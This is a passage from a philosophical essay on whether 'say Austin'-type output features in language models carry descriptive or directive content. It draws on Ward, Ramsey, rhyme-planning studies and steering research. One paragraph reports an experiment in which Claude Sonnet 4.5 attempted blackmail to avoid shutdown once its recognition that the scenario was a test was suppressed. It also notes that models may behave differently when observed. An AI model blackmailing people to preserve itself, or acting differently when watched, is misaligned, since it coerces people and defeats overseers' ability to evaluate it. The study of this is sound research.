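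A chatbot has a role of this kind, the helpful Assistant. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that is active in ordinary text about dialogue and the notion of an assistant, and robustly active when Claude 3 Sonnet is talking with a user. They speculate that it is important in representing the model's Assistant persona. When they set it to minus two times its maximum activation, the model dropped the persona and answered questions more like a human. A model that has only been pretrained needs a representation of assistants to predict what they write in stories and transcripts. After post-training, the model has to write the Assistant's replies itself, and a representation of what the Assistant does can both describe the character and keep the model behaving like it.

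The forecast view can also explain this experiment by saying that the network is only predicting what the Assistant would write. As with "say Austin", this explanation becomes less convincing the more reward training has shaped the feature. It would help to compare the feature before and after post-training, and to check whether later layers use it differently when the model is summarising a story in which the Assistant is only a character.

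## The view that output features only cause outputs

A fourth view denies that the "say Austin" features have content, which the forecast, instruction and pushmi-pullyu views all assume. On this view, the text activates the features, the features raise the logit of "Austin", and this usually causes the model to write the word. Calling any of these steps a forecast or an order adds nothing to the explanation.

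### The job a representation has to do

In *Representation Reconsidered*, Ramsey (2007) poses what he calls the job description challenge, which is to explain what a physical state does in its system that makes it a representation. He says he became interested in the problem in the mid-1980s as a graduate student in San Diego, where researchers were developing connectionist models, forerunners of today's neural networks. He kept asking how the models' internal nodes served as representations, and people often shrugged and replied, "what else could they be doing?"

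Theories of content don't answer Ramsey's challenge, because they assume that a state represents something and then try to work out what. Ramsey asks whether the state represents anything at all, and he thinks many states that scientists call representations fail to meet the challenge. His main example is the receptor, a state that reliably becomes active when a certain condition holds. The immune system reliably responds to infections, but nobody thinks its job is to represent them. Ramsey therefore describes receptors as "relay circuits or causal mediators". If responding reliably were enough, the claim that thinking involves representations would mean only that it involves states with regular causes.

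This argument also applies to features other than output features. Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the passages that activate it, which shows only that the feature is a receptor. To show that the "Texas" feature is more than a receptor, one has to look at how the network uses it.

Ramsey does accept two kinds of representation, both from older theories that treat the mind as a computer working on symbols. One is a symbol in an internal model that stands for part of the thing modeled. The other is the input or output of a smaller computation within a larger one. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, explores whether language models have anything like the first kind. A defender of content could argue that the Dallas circuit contains the second kind, because one computation goes from Dallas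 to Texas and another from Texas to Austin. "Texas" is then the output of one and the input of the other, and "Say Austin", as the output of the second, might count too. But this assumes that the network divides into such computations, and Ramsey doubts that connectionist theories need representations of either kind.

Other philosophers think he dismisses receptors too quickly. Robert Rupert argues that detector states are representations when they belong to a cognitive system. *Representation Re-construed* argues that receptors are representations if people regard the whole system as an organism, which would explain why scientists don't attribute representations to everything that responds. Neither argument clearly applies to language models, since whether they are cognitive systems is disputed and few people regard them as organisms.

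Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, describes a middle category called statistical encoding, in which a state compresses regularities in data, as the internal states of neural networks do. Some theories reasonably call this representation. Wu's stronger notion of representation applies only to states that stand for something, can misrepresent it, and are later used in ways that depend on what they are about. The "say Austin" feature easily counts as a statistical encoding, so the view that it only causes an output is most plausible as a denial that it is a representation in the stronger sense.

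### Triggers

Ramsey's argument is about states that seem to describe. On its own, it allows that "say Austin" could still be an instruction, since instructions don't have to track anything. Ward extends the challenge to directive states, by which she means any states that shape what a system does, whether or not they have content. Some things outside the mind clearly have directive content, such as furniture assembly instructions, or the footprints on the floor of an airport scanner that show travellers where to stand. It is hard to say what distinguishes these from a door stop, which also affects what happens but doesn't represent the command to stop.

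Ward calls the directive counterpart of a receptor a trigger, a state that reliably brings about a specific behaviour without representing it. She takes one example, the heart, from the philosopher Carolyn Price. Its contractions distribute oxygen and nutrients around the body, but it would be odd to say that the heart tells the blood to distribute them. Another example is a motoneuron in the spinal cord, a nerve cell whose fibre runs out to a muscle. When it fires, the muscle is more likely to contract. Ward says that the firing merely causes the contraction and does not mean "contract muscle!"

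The motoneuron is the closer match for an output feature. Like the "say Austin" feature, it is near the end of a long chain of processing, makes one particular result more likely, and is naturally named with a command.

Ward takes no position on receptors, so her argument can't show that a feature has no content at all. Someone who holds that "say Austin" has no content needs both her argument against directive content and one like Ramsey's against descriptive content. One could consistently accept only hers and treat the feature as a forecast.

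### One outcome by different means

According to Ward, a directive state counts as a representation if and only if it meets two requirements. First, it must make a specific causal contribution to an outcome, so that a small change in the state makes a small change in the outcome. Second, that contribution must be "decouplable from any particular behavior", meaning that the state could bring about the same outcome through different behaviours.

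Her main example is a state in the premotor cortex, a part of the brain that helps to prepare movements. When the state is active, a monkey grasps an object. The monkey may use different fingers or start from a different hand position, and activity further along adjusts the grip if the object is slippery or awkwardly shaped, but the monkey still ends up holding it. Saying that the state represents grasping helps to explain why the result stays the same. A list of muscle contractions wouldn't, because the list changes every time.

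Similarly, a honeybee's dance for a patch of flowers leads other bees there, but how they must fly depends on the wind. Ward counts the dance as a directive representation because it gets bees to that location by whatever flight the conditions require.

The condition is about what a state could do. A brain state that has always produced grasping with the same movement is still a representation if it would produce grasping by another movement after the loss of a finger or with an obstacle in the way. Observing that a state has always worked in the same way therefore can't refute the claim that it is a representation. To test the claim, a researcher has to block the usual movement and see whether the state produces grasping by another one.

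Ward justifies the condition by arguing that talk of content should help to explain something. She quotes the philosopher Tim van Gelder, who asks of cases where it doesn't, "why on earth suppose it to be so?" If a state prompts the same behaviour in every circumstance, its causes and effects already explain what it does.

Price shares this starting point but locates the flexibility in a movement's function, which can vary from one occasion to another. For her, a directive representation represents a goal, and mentioning the goal shows why a movement was appropriate. People raise an arm to greet a friend or to shield their eyes, so explaining the movement requires the goal it served on that occasion. Explaining the heart's pumping doesn't require a goal, because pumping always has the same function.

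Ward finds two ways to read this proposal and rejects both. Price may mean that a behaviour whose function varies must come from a representation. But a bacterium whips its tail sometimes to escape and sometimes to reach food, and its inner workings might be too simple to represent anything. Or Price may also require that different states can cause the same movement, and that the movement's function depends on which state caused it. Ward sees no reason why whether one state is a representation should depend on whether other states can cause the same movement. She also objects to excluding behaviour that always has one function. An animal might have a state that takes it back to its birthplace to mate, by swimming in water and by flying in air. Ward thinks the state could represent that destination, although every journey has the same function.

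Whether an output feature has content can depend on which of these accounts is right. The word "Austin" can answer a question, complete an address or name an actor. On the simpler reading of Price, this is enough for whatever produces the word to have content, however crude the mechanism. On the other reading, a late feature that is active in all three cases doesn't have content, because it is the same state each time and so can't determine which function the word has. Ward's test is about how the feature produces the word, regardless of the word's various uses.

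### A feature in the last layer

Suppose a "say Austin" feature belongs to the final MLP. Nothing comes after it except a rescaling step and the unembedding matrix. If its activity is $f$ and its direction is $\mathbf{d}$, it adds roughly

$$\Delta z_{\text{Austin}} = \frac{f\,(\mathbf{w}_{\text{Austin}}\cdot\mathbf{d})}{s}$$

to the logit of "Austin". Here $\mathbf{w}_{\text{Austin}}$ is the matrix's row for that token, and $s$ is the rescaling factor, which depends on the size of the whole final vector.

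The feature passes the first half of Ward's test because its contribution is specific. If researchers rotate $\mathbf{d}$ toward the row for "Sacramento", the word that the feature promotes changes accordingly.

The feature fails the other half of the test. It can make "Austin" more likely only by raising this logit relative to the others. With $f=4$, a dot product of 0.5 and $s=1$, it raises the logit by 2, which takes "Austin" from 10 per cent to about 45. If the rest of the vector is larger and $s=2$, it raises the logit by 1, and "Austin" reaches only about 23 per cent. Circumstances change the size of the effect but not how the feature produces it. If another feature cancels the effect, nothing later in the network can try another route. The feature is therefore a trigger, like the motoneuron, and unlike the monkey's motor system, which can adjust its grip on a slippery object.

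When a transformer processes a token, attention at each layer uses what earlier positions held when they entered that layer. The final MLP adds its output after the last attention layer, so a feature in that output can influence the rest of the text only through the token that the model writes.

Features in earlier layers can have more roles. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, estimated for each layer which directions in the model's activity make a given word more likely, either immediately or later in the text, averaged over a thousand prompts. From about a third of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5 until shortly before the end, the most active of these directions often stood for ideas that the model was working with but not about to write. In the last few layers, they stood for the predicted next token instead,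 a stage called the "motor" regime in the study. Part of this change comes from the method, which is almost the same as the logit lens that close to the output.

The researchers also disabled the 1 per cent of attention heads in the middle range that were best at copying these directions from one position to later ones. The model's most probable next token changed at only 5 per cent of positions, against 2 per cent when they disabled random heads. But when they planted an idea in the model's activity and asked about it, disabling the chosen heads cut the rate at which the model reported the idea from 54 per cent to 9. This result does not depend on what the method reads off in the last layers, and it shows that states in the middle of the network have uses other than choosing the next token.

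On Ward's account, a directive representation has to lead to the same outcome by different routes, so having many effects isn't enough to make output features directive. The obvious candidates are features for a rhyme that are active well before the end of the line, because many different wordings can lead to the same last word.

### Objections to Ward's condition

If we divide behaviours finely enough, every state seems to have several means of producing its effect. A motoneuron can make its muscle contract by releasing its chemical signal at some of their many junctions or at others. A heart can pump blood at 80 beats a minute or at 90. A "say Austin" feature in a cross-layer transcoder seems even more flexible, since it can write to the output of several layers, and each could count as a separate means of producing the word.

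Ward offers two possible replies. The first is that the purpose of an explanation determines which differences in behaviour matter. For example, physiologists rarely care which junctions were active. The drawback is that a state would be a representation relative to one explanation and not to another. The second is that two behaviours differ only if the consumer of the state treats them as different. Ward admits that this might only move the problem, or become circular.

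The reply about consumers gives a clear answer for a last-layer feature, because its only consumer is the unembedding matrix, which adds up whatever reaches it regardless of the layer it came from. Earlier features are harder to judge, because later layers may respond to the same contribution in different ways. This difficulty isn't specific to Ward's account. Perceptual theories face a similar one, since an object seen from a millimetre farther away is, strictly, a different stimulus.

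Ward's view conflicts more directly with that of signalling-game theorists, who would count "say Austin" as an instruction because it always pushes the output the same way. Ward thinks this uniformity makes it a trigger rather than an instruction.

She answers that these theorists ask a different question. They assume that something is a signal and ask whether its content is directive or descriptive, whereas she asks whether it has content at all. If a fixed response were enough for content, the heart would count as giving orders to the blood. She adds that the two sides could agree if the fixed link is between a signal and a distant outcome, which the receiver can reach by different movements.

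A signalling theorist could reply that blood is a poor comparison. Blood moves under pressure because of physics, but the unembedding matrix responds to a certain direction by raising the logit of "Austin" only because training happened to match the two. Different training could have given "Austin" another direction, just as a community could have chosen another word for butter, and such arbitrary pairings are typical of signals. But the motoneuron weakens this reply too. Evolution could presumably have linked nerve and muscle through a different chemical, and it still isn't obvious that the nerve cell is telling the muscle anything. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether an arbitrary link with a fixed response counts as a representation, and no measurement on a network would settle it.

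The last objection is that Ward contradicts scientists, who regularly say that brain states represent motor commands even when those states can't produce flexible behaviour. Ward accepts that her view is "quite revisionary". She thinks scientists use the word "represent" too freely, and she cites surveys in which they were often unsure when it applies to brain activity. Her view would require less revision in interpretability research, where "say" is only an informal label.

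Training adjusts the size of a feature's push to match the evidence, so a push of 2 can be too large or too small. Defenders of the forecast view may cite this as support, but a trigger can have the same property. Evolution has adjusted the heart rate to the body's needs, and a heart can beat too fast or too slowly, but we don't conclude that its rate is a claim about how much oxygen the muscles need. To show that a push is a forecast, one would have to find a part of the network that uses it as information, and no part uses a last-layer feature that way.

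### Whether internal states are the right evidence

Friedman and Duede argue that the usual way of attributing attitudes to a language model is unreliable, whether or not it finds an attitude. Researchers pick an internal state, list the typical marks of a belief, desire or intention, and check how many the state has. Friedman and Duede think such checks usually cover too few situations to rule out other explanations. They don't argue that output features are triggers.

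Their clearest cases concern belief. One group trained a classifier to tell true statements from false ones using a model's internal activity, but the training statements were all affirmative, and the classifier failed on negated ones. Even a classifier that handled negation might not have found beliefs. A person can accept something as a basis for acting without believing it, as an engineer may assume that a bridge is at its weakest when calculating a safe load. Acceptance varies with the stakes and belief is supposed not to, so telling them apart requires changing the stakes and watching what the person does.

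Friedman and Duede apply the same reasoning to Iwan Williams's argument that output features lack the commitment typical of intentions. His evidence was that features for several rhyming words were active at once and influenced the line. They reply that people who are committed to a plan also keep a fallback in mind and choose steps that leave it open. The same activity is compatible with a committed planner who has a fallback and with a system that has no plan. This is a good objection to Williams's conclusion, but it doesn't show that the features are commitments.

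Instead, Friedman and Duede recommend studying behaviour while varying the prompt, the available tools, the preceding conversation, and the model's training or standing instructions. They want severe tests, which a model would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis were false. In one experiment they cite, researchers asked models about issues such as a ban on single-use plastics, and also had them choose between disposable and reusable utensils. After the models debated or read about the subject, both their stated views and their choices shifted. The researchers found this without looking inside the models. Friedman and Duede concede that internal methods may still produce important results, though not "the whole or even the largest part of the story".

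Goldstein and Levinstein, who defend content, grant that behavioural evidence about language models is more limited than it is for people, but point out that we have complete access to a model's internal states and not to a person's. They argue that these states meet the main conditions of several theories of representation. Access alone doesn't answer Friedman and Duede, who accept that we can see the states but doubt that we know how to read them. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, partly agree. They think findings about models' internal workings increasingly undermine the idea that models merely imitate language, but only when combined with a theory of what understanding is.

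A better answer is that much of the internal evidence is already behavioural. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced "Texas" with "California", the evidence was that the model wrote "Sacramento". The criticism is then that they tried too few situations, which researchers can fix by trying more. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* combines behavioural and internal evidence. It compares a language model's moves toward a goal on a grid with the best possible moves, varying the grid's size, the obstacles and the goals, and also analyses the model's internal representations.

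Behaviour alone can also mislead. In the study of Claude's internal workspace, researchers put Sonnet 4.5 in an invented scenario where it could blackmail an executive who was about to shut it down. It attempted blackmail in none of 180 trials. When they removed the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" from its activity, it did so in 13 of 180. The model still refused in most trials, often on ethical grounds, and removing the directions may have had other effects. But someone who had seen only the original trials would have overestimated how firmly the model refuses blackmail, because it had refused partly because it recognised the scenario as a test. Friedman and Duede acknowledge that models may behave differently when they detect that someone is observing them, which is a problem for a method that relies mainly on observation.

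Their doubt also affects some conclusions about output features more than others. To show that an early "say" feature promotes a word by different means, researchers would need to test it in many contexts and under many kinds of interference. They don't need a sample of prompts to conclude that a last-layer feature is a trigger, in Ward's sense, because the architecture gives the feature only one route to the output in every context.

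## Planned words in poems and the test of flexible means

Ward requires that a directive representation be able to bring about one outcome by different means. Features in the earlier layers are the best candidates for meeting this requirement, because they can affect words that the model has not yet produced. Rhyming verse is a good place to look for such features, because the previous line limits how a line can end but leaves open the words that lead up to the ending.

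### A couplet about a carrot

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a rhyming couplet and gave it the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Taking the most probable token at each step, the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected the model to improvise, writing most of the line without regard to the rhyme and then finding a last word that fitted. It might instead have planned, starting from one or more candidate last words and writing a line to suit them.

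The attribution graph for the word "rabbit" suggested planning instead. Features active on "it", at the end of the first line, excite features for words that rhyme with "it". These in turn excite features for "rabbit" and "habit", which are active on the newline token before the second line. The "rabbit" features feed into a separate group of "say rabbit" features, which are active just before the last word and promote it directly.

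To test the graph, the researchers kept the second line as far as "starving" and changed only features at the line break. Without any change, the model gave "rabbit" a probability of 81 per cent and "habit" 19 per cent. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, "habit" rose to 95 per cent. When they suppressed the features for both words and injected a "green" feature from another poem, the three most likely completions all ended in "green". They repeated the injection at each token of the prompt, and it worked only at the line break.

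The planned word also affected the words before it. In the graph for "like", the "rabbit" features promote features that are active before comparisons such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model completed the line beginning "His hunger was" with "a powerful habit" instead of "like a starving rabbit". They also had the model write the whole second line 500 times under each intervention.

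| Change at the line break | Most common last words |
|---|---|
| None | habit 34%, it 34%, rabbit 22% |
| Suppress "rabbit" | it 44%, habit 26%, rabbit 2% |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit" | it 30%, no other word above 1% |
| Suppress both and inject "green" | green 73%, sheen 3%, red 2% |
| Suppress "rhymes with it" and inject "rhymes with ee" | glee 14%, see 5% |

In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers injected the feature for either "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the injected word 70 per cent of the time. They print one line ending in "hare" as a success for "rabbit", so the feature may promote the animal as much as the word. The 70 per cent doesn't show how often the model plans unaided. The researchers found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their transcoder missed some or because the model doesn't always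 plan. They also used strong interventions, suppressing features to minus ten times their normal activity or beyond.

### Which states pass Ward's test

The "rabbit" features at the line break pass the test only if they help to produce the words that lead up to the ending. It isn't enough that many different lines end in "rabbit", because the lines would vary even if the features only stored a word for the model to look up at the last position. In that case the features would act the same way every time, by raising one logit. The change from "like a starving" to "a powerful" is evidence that the features do help to produce the earlier words, so I count them as passing in this couplet.

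There is also some evidence that the model can reach a planned word indirectly. After "His hunger was like a starving", a noun should come next, and "green" fits badly. When the "green" feature was injected, the model sometimes wrote "green" immediately, but it also wrote "gremlin green" and "rat's green", adding a noun so that the line could still end in "green". "Gremlin" begins with the same letters as "green", so the feature may have promoted a fragment of the word, but that doesn't explain "rat's green".

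The rhyme features pass the test of flexible means more clearly than the planned words do. When "rabbit", the usual way of making the rhyme, is suppressed, the model ends the line with "habit" instead. When "habit" is suppressed as well, many lines still end in "it". The constant outcome is a line that ends with the right sound, and "rabbit" is one way of getting it.

It is less clear whether "say a capital" passes the test of flexible means. In the Dallas circuit, the same features contribute to "Austin", "Sacramento" or "Albany", depending on which other features are active. If each name counts as a different behaviour, the features produce one outcome, a capital's name, by several means. But saying "Albany" is an instance of naming a capital, whereas moving the fingers in a certain way is a means to holding an object. It would be better evidence if the model began with "the city of" and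 the features stayed active until a capital's name appeared, because they would then be directing the model to an outcome beyond the next token. The published interventions record only the next token, so I would not yet credit "say a capital" with directive content on Ward's account.

The "say rabbit" features fail Ward's test. They are active when "rabbit" is due and work by raising its logit. If the sampler picks another word, their effect ends, and any return to "rabbit" has to come from the features at the line break or from newly active ones. However, Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found a few "say" features in the open model Qwen-3 that are active several words early, such as a "say night" feature that is active before the model writes "in the night". Despite its "say" label, such a feature could pass Ward's test if it also helps to produce "in the".

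### The same feature on the written word

The "green" feature that Lindsey and colleagues injected is also active on the written word "green" in many contexts, including when it is misspelled. They conclude that the model represents planned words with the ordinary features for those words, not special planning features. Hanna and Ameisen report the same for planned words in Qwen-3.

This makes it hard to give the feature a single content. If it always means "end the line with 'green'", then it also means that when the model processes a sentence about lawns, where nothing carries out the instruction. If it always means that the current word is "green", it is false at the line break, although the model has made no mistake there. The content still changes with position if features only forecast, because the feature might then mean "this line will end in 'green'" at the line break, but it would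 mean something different on the written word.

The feature on its own seems to supply only a topic, as the word "butter" does on Anscombe's grocery list. Whether it describes or directs seems to depend on how later components use it, and they can respond to it differently at different positions. This view extends Iwan Williams's suggestion that an output feature may describe in the middle of a prompt and direct at the end.

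If this is right, the question of what the "green" feature means is incomplete unless it specifies where the feature is active and what responds to it there. The attribution graphs partly answer this for the "rabbit" features at the line break, where both the comparison features and the "say rabbit" features respond to them. Similar graphs for a passage containing the written word "rabbit" would show whether different components respond to the features there. If the same components responded in the same way, the case that the features have two contents would be much weaker.

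### Planning or storing early

A rival explanation of the poem results is that the model computes useful information at the line break and retrieves it through attention when it produces the rhyme. The stored information could help later without guiding the text in between. Researchers were already studying such early storage before the carrot couplet. Hanna and Ameisen cite a 2024 paper by Wu and colleagues as an example of work on representations that don't help predict the next token.

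Hanna and Ameisen define planning by two conditions. In forward planning, a representation of a word causes the model to write that word later. In backward planning, the representation also causes the model to write a context in which the word fits. In their example, "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent "Austin" when it has processed only "Texas". If removing that representation stops the model from writing "Austin", the model is planning forward. It is planning backward only if the representation also helps to cause "is", which is unlikely because a model can predict "is" without knowing the capital.

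They tested for both in five Qwen-3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion weights. One task was to complete "Someone who handles financial records is". The answer is "an accountant", so a model that writes "an" must in some sense have anticipated the noun. The smallest models always wrote "a", while the largest model wrote "an" in over 80 per cent of the cases that called for it. In the largest model, features for "accountant" activated features that promote "an". Setting the planned-word features to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made it more likely.

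The "accountant" features might have promoted "an" directly, because their decoder directions line up with that token. The researchers checked this by boosting these features while holding all others fixed. The effect was much weaker, so most of the influence passed through other features. This is a small but clear example of a state causing a word other than the one it represents.

The couplets gave a weaker result. Near the end of the second line, Qwen-3 typically activates features for an approaching line end, which lead it to attend back to the first line and retrieve the rhyme sound. Hanna and Ameisen replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those from another couplet. The larger models then used the new rhyme in up to about 40 per cent of cases, compared with about 60 per cent when they rhymed normally, so the features contribute to forward planning. To test for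 backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from the altered line and from the original line, and compared how often the model reached the new rhyme from each. The rates were equal, so the altered line had not prepared for the new rhyme. Storing and retrieving the rhyme sound explains most of the rhyming in these models.

A few couplets in the largest model did involve early "say" features for a specific word. When the researchers steered with such features in the middle of simple stories, the model sometimes wrote a whole phrase to fit the word, such as "had a recurring dream". Larger models did this more often, but few outputs were coherent while also containing the word and adapting to it, and the results depended on the steering strength.

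Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried to reproduce the line-break result in four open models with between 0.6 and 2.6 billion weights. When the prompt stopped at the line break and the model had to write the whole next line, injecting a feature for a rhyme word there strongly affected the line, but not its last word. In Gemma 2 2B, the injected word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which opens with the injected word and keeps the poem's original rhyme. In Haiku, by contrast, injecting "green" at the same place put "green" at the end of the line.

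Ward counts Gemma's "around" feature as a trigger even at the line break, because it prompts the next word regardless of the effect on the line. But the comparison with Haiku is not a fair test of the models, because Haiku is far larger and the features were found in different ways. Jacopin chose features by the words their decoders promote, which favours say-X features, while Lindsey and colleagues found theirs by tracing back from a completed rhyme.

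Jacopin then ran a test that doesn't depend on features. He took pairs of poems that were identical except for the last word of the third line, so their fourth lines needed different rhymes. At the line break, he replaced Gemma's entire state in one poem with its state from the other, at every layer. The model switched to the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, against 4 without the replacement, a difference within chance. The two states differed, so the line break carried some information about the rhyme word, but the model did not use it to choose the next rhyme. Jacopin treats this as a limit on where the Haiku result applies, not a refutation of it, because planning may appear only in larger models.

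*Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that probes predict the coming rhyme word best from the last word of the first line and from the line break, and that the signal at the line break appears only in larger Qwen, Gemma and Llama models. This fits the idea that planning grows with scale, but probes can't show that the larger models plan, because Jacopin's result shows that a state can contain information about a rhyme that the model doesn't use.

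*What's the plan?* (2026) is more positive, reporting evidence of forward and backward planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights, on rhymes and on questions with a known answer. When Jacopin repeated that study's steering method, Llama 3.2 3B's rhyme rate fell from 60 to 30 per cent, but Gemma 2 2B rhymed more often. He concludes that the method changes how often a model rhymes but doesn't control which word it uses. Rhyme may also be an unusually easy case. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) reports that a search for similar features for code and cooking in small models found no comparable clusters, and so couldn't locate any planning there.

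The evidence for backward planning is therefore good for Claude 3.5 Haiku in some poems, modest for Qwen-3 14B in short phrases, and poor for smaller models. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that pretraining may do little to encourage planning because the next word always comes from the real text. A model that fails to prepare for "accountant" still receives "an" and can predict the noun from there. A model trained on its own output must instead continue from the word it produced, even if that word fits badly. If so, we should expect plans to develop during reward training.

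### Plans and forecasts

Backward planning rules out mere storage, but a good forecaster of other people's poems would show the same pattern. Poets lead up to their rhymes, so a forecaster should use the likely endings to predict the words before them. If $e$ stands for a possible ending, the probability of the next word $w$ is

$$p(w) = \sum_e p(e)\,p(w \mid e)$$

Suppose a line has a 0.6 probability of ending in "rabbit" and a 0.4 probability of ending in "habit" (the numbers are invented). If the next word is "like" with probability 0.5 in lines that end in "rabbit" and 0.1 in lines that end in "habit", its overall probability is 0.30 + 0.04 = 0.34. If an experimenter removes "rabbit" and leaves only "habit", the probability of "like" falls to 0.10. Haiku changed its line in the same direction, so the change is not evidence that "rabbit" was an instruction.

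If someone inserts words that rarely lead to "rabbit", a forecaster should lower the probability of that ending, while a planner should look for another way to reach it. "Rat's green" looks like the planner's response, but the researchers were forcing the "green" feature on, so the model could not easily abandon it. A better experiment would let the model form its own "rabbit" features, insert a few awkward words, and measure how often it still ends on "rabbit". Researchers would need to compare this with how often human poets recover from such a start, since an accurate forecaster would match the human rate.

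### Words that are ready to be said and used for something else

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Claude's internal workspace, bears on a wider version of the question. Its method finds directions that make a given word more likely, so it selects states that the model is ready to put into words. Most of the experiments then test whether the model also uses these states for other purposes by swapping one word's direction for another's and leaving the rest of the state unchanged.

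One experiment repeats the poem result with this method. Given a first line about a soldier who marched into the night, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had "fight" among its active directions at the start of the second line and ended the line with "the coming fight". When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", it wrote "the morning light". The swap also changed the word before the rhyme, from "coming" to "morning", so this is another case of a planned word influencing the words before it.

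Other experiments used words that the model was not going to write. The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" leads to the answer 8, and the "spider" direction is active along the way. When the researchers swapped it for "ant", the answer became 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, the swap produced the answer that matched the new word in 54 per cent of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate word took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer, which suggests that the "spider" direction did not work only because it already contained a trace of "8".

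The researchers also tested whether one direction can serve several purposes. They replaced the direction for "France" with the one for "China" in prompts about France's capital, language and continent, and the model answered each as if the question had been about China. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, these swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled their strength. They worked best for countries and worst for numbers, perhaps because the directions for number words don't capture how the model represents small numbers.

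To test how much it matters that a concept is ready to be put into words, the researchers built a separate representation of each intermediate concept and split it into two parts. The first, a combination of the word directions, accounted for only about 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, and the second was the remainder. Swapping the first part changed the answer in 61 per cent of 90 trials, and swapping the second did so in 28 per cent. When the researchers also prevented the second part from reactivating the word directions, swapping it changed the answer in 6 per cent. On these questions, the model's reasoning therefore relied mostly on the part of the representation that could be put into words.

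The "spider" direction fits the descriptive reading best. In the leg question, it represents which animal the question is about. When the researchers replaced it with "ant", the model gave the wrong answer that a mistaken belief about the animal would produce. No part of that process is directed at writing "spider". Similarly, a person thinking of a spider could say "spider" if asked, but we don't conclude that their thought is an order to say the word.

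A model can also be ready to say a word without saying it. In another test, the researchers injected the direction for "lightning" while the model processed a user's message, then asked whether it had detected an injected thought. The model reported lightning when it answered that question but did not write the word earlier in its reply. If the direction were a trigger for "lightning", the model would have written the word wherever it could.

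This also counts against treating these directions as pushmi-pullyu representations, at least on the strict reading, since the model uses "spider" as information without moving toward saying it. But the "fight" direction in the couplet guides the line toward its word. The same type of state describes in one setting and directs in another, as the "green" feature appears to do in Haiku.

A model may not be using a direction even when it is active. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and replaced the "Spanish" direction with the "French" one. The model then said the language was French and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language, but it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Although the "Spanish" direction was about equally active in all these tasks, the continuation evidently relied on something else. In another experiment, the model needed a concept's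 directions in earlier layers to avoid mentioning the concept but not to name it, which required the directions in later layers. An early state that makes a word easier to say can therefore also help the model leave it out.

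## Do detecting and driving come apart in the same feature?

The "green" feature in Haiku and the "fight" direction in Sonnet seem to describe at one position in a text and direct at another. A simpler possibility is that some features detect what the text contains, others drive what the model writes, and few do both. Output features would then have little or no descriptive content. Several groups have tried to measure how much the two roles overlap, and their answers depend a good deal on what they count as detecting.

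### From neurons to output features

The early work concerned single neurons. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, multiplied the vector that each neuron writes by the unembedding matrix, as in the logit lens. This gives one weight $w_t$ for each token in the vocabulary $V$. They then looked at the shape of the whole list of weights, using two standard statistics:

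$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_t \left(\frac{w_t-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^3, \qquad \text{kurtosis} = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_t \left(\frac{w_t-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4$$

Here $\mu$ is the average weight and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Suppose a neuron gives 10 tokens out of 50,000 a weight of 1 and the rest a weight of 0. Its kurtosis is about 5,000, compared with 3 for a bell curve, and its skew is about 71. Gurnee and colleagues call this a prediction neuron. If the 10 weights are −1 instead, the kurtosis is the same but the skew is about −71. This is a suppression neuron. A partition neuron raises part of the vocabulary and lowers the rest, so its weights have a high variance. Bloom and Lin later sorted SAE features into the same three kinds.

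These statistics come from the weights alone, so they don't show what activates a neuron, and they cover only direct effects. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports a test of neurons that recur in separately trained copies of the model. Setting their outputs to zero changed the model's predictions, while doing the same to all the other neurons hardly did. Recurring neurons in the early layers seemed to matter most, although prediction neurons are typical of the later ones. A neuron can therefore strongly affect the output without promoting any particular word.

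*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "output feature" for a feature that causes some property of the output that is easy to explain in natural language. Its example, from layer 32 of Google's Gemma 2 9B, makes the model write words related to reputation, but the passages that activate it have no simple description.

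Paulo and colleagues scored explanations of features in two ways. To test an explanation of what activates a feature, they asked a language model to use it to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage were ones that activate the feature. To test an explanation $z$ of a feature's effects, they measured how much more probable a language model found $z$ after it had seen text written under steering:

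$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{steered text})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{ordinary text})\big]$$

A score of 3 means the steered text made the explanation about 20 times as probable. Across features, the two kinds of score had a slight negative correlation, so features whose activating passages were harder to explain tended to have effects that were a little easier to explain.

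Such features may still detect something. Paulo and colleagues point out that the reputation feature is active in passages where the likely next words concern reputation. A full description of these passages would be long, and so hard to write, because it would have to cover everything that makes reputation likely to come up. That means approximating what the model has computed by layer 32. Someone who favours the forecast view could add that there is also a short description, which is that words about reputation come next.

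### Input scores and output scores

The strongest case for separate roles comes from Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. They drew 100 random features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, for totals of 2,600 and 4,200 features. For each feature, they listed the 20 tokens with the highest logit-lens weights. Both of their scores use this list, $\ell$.

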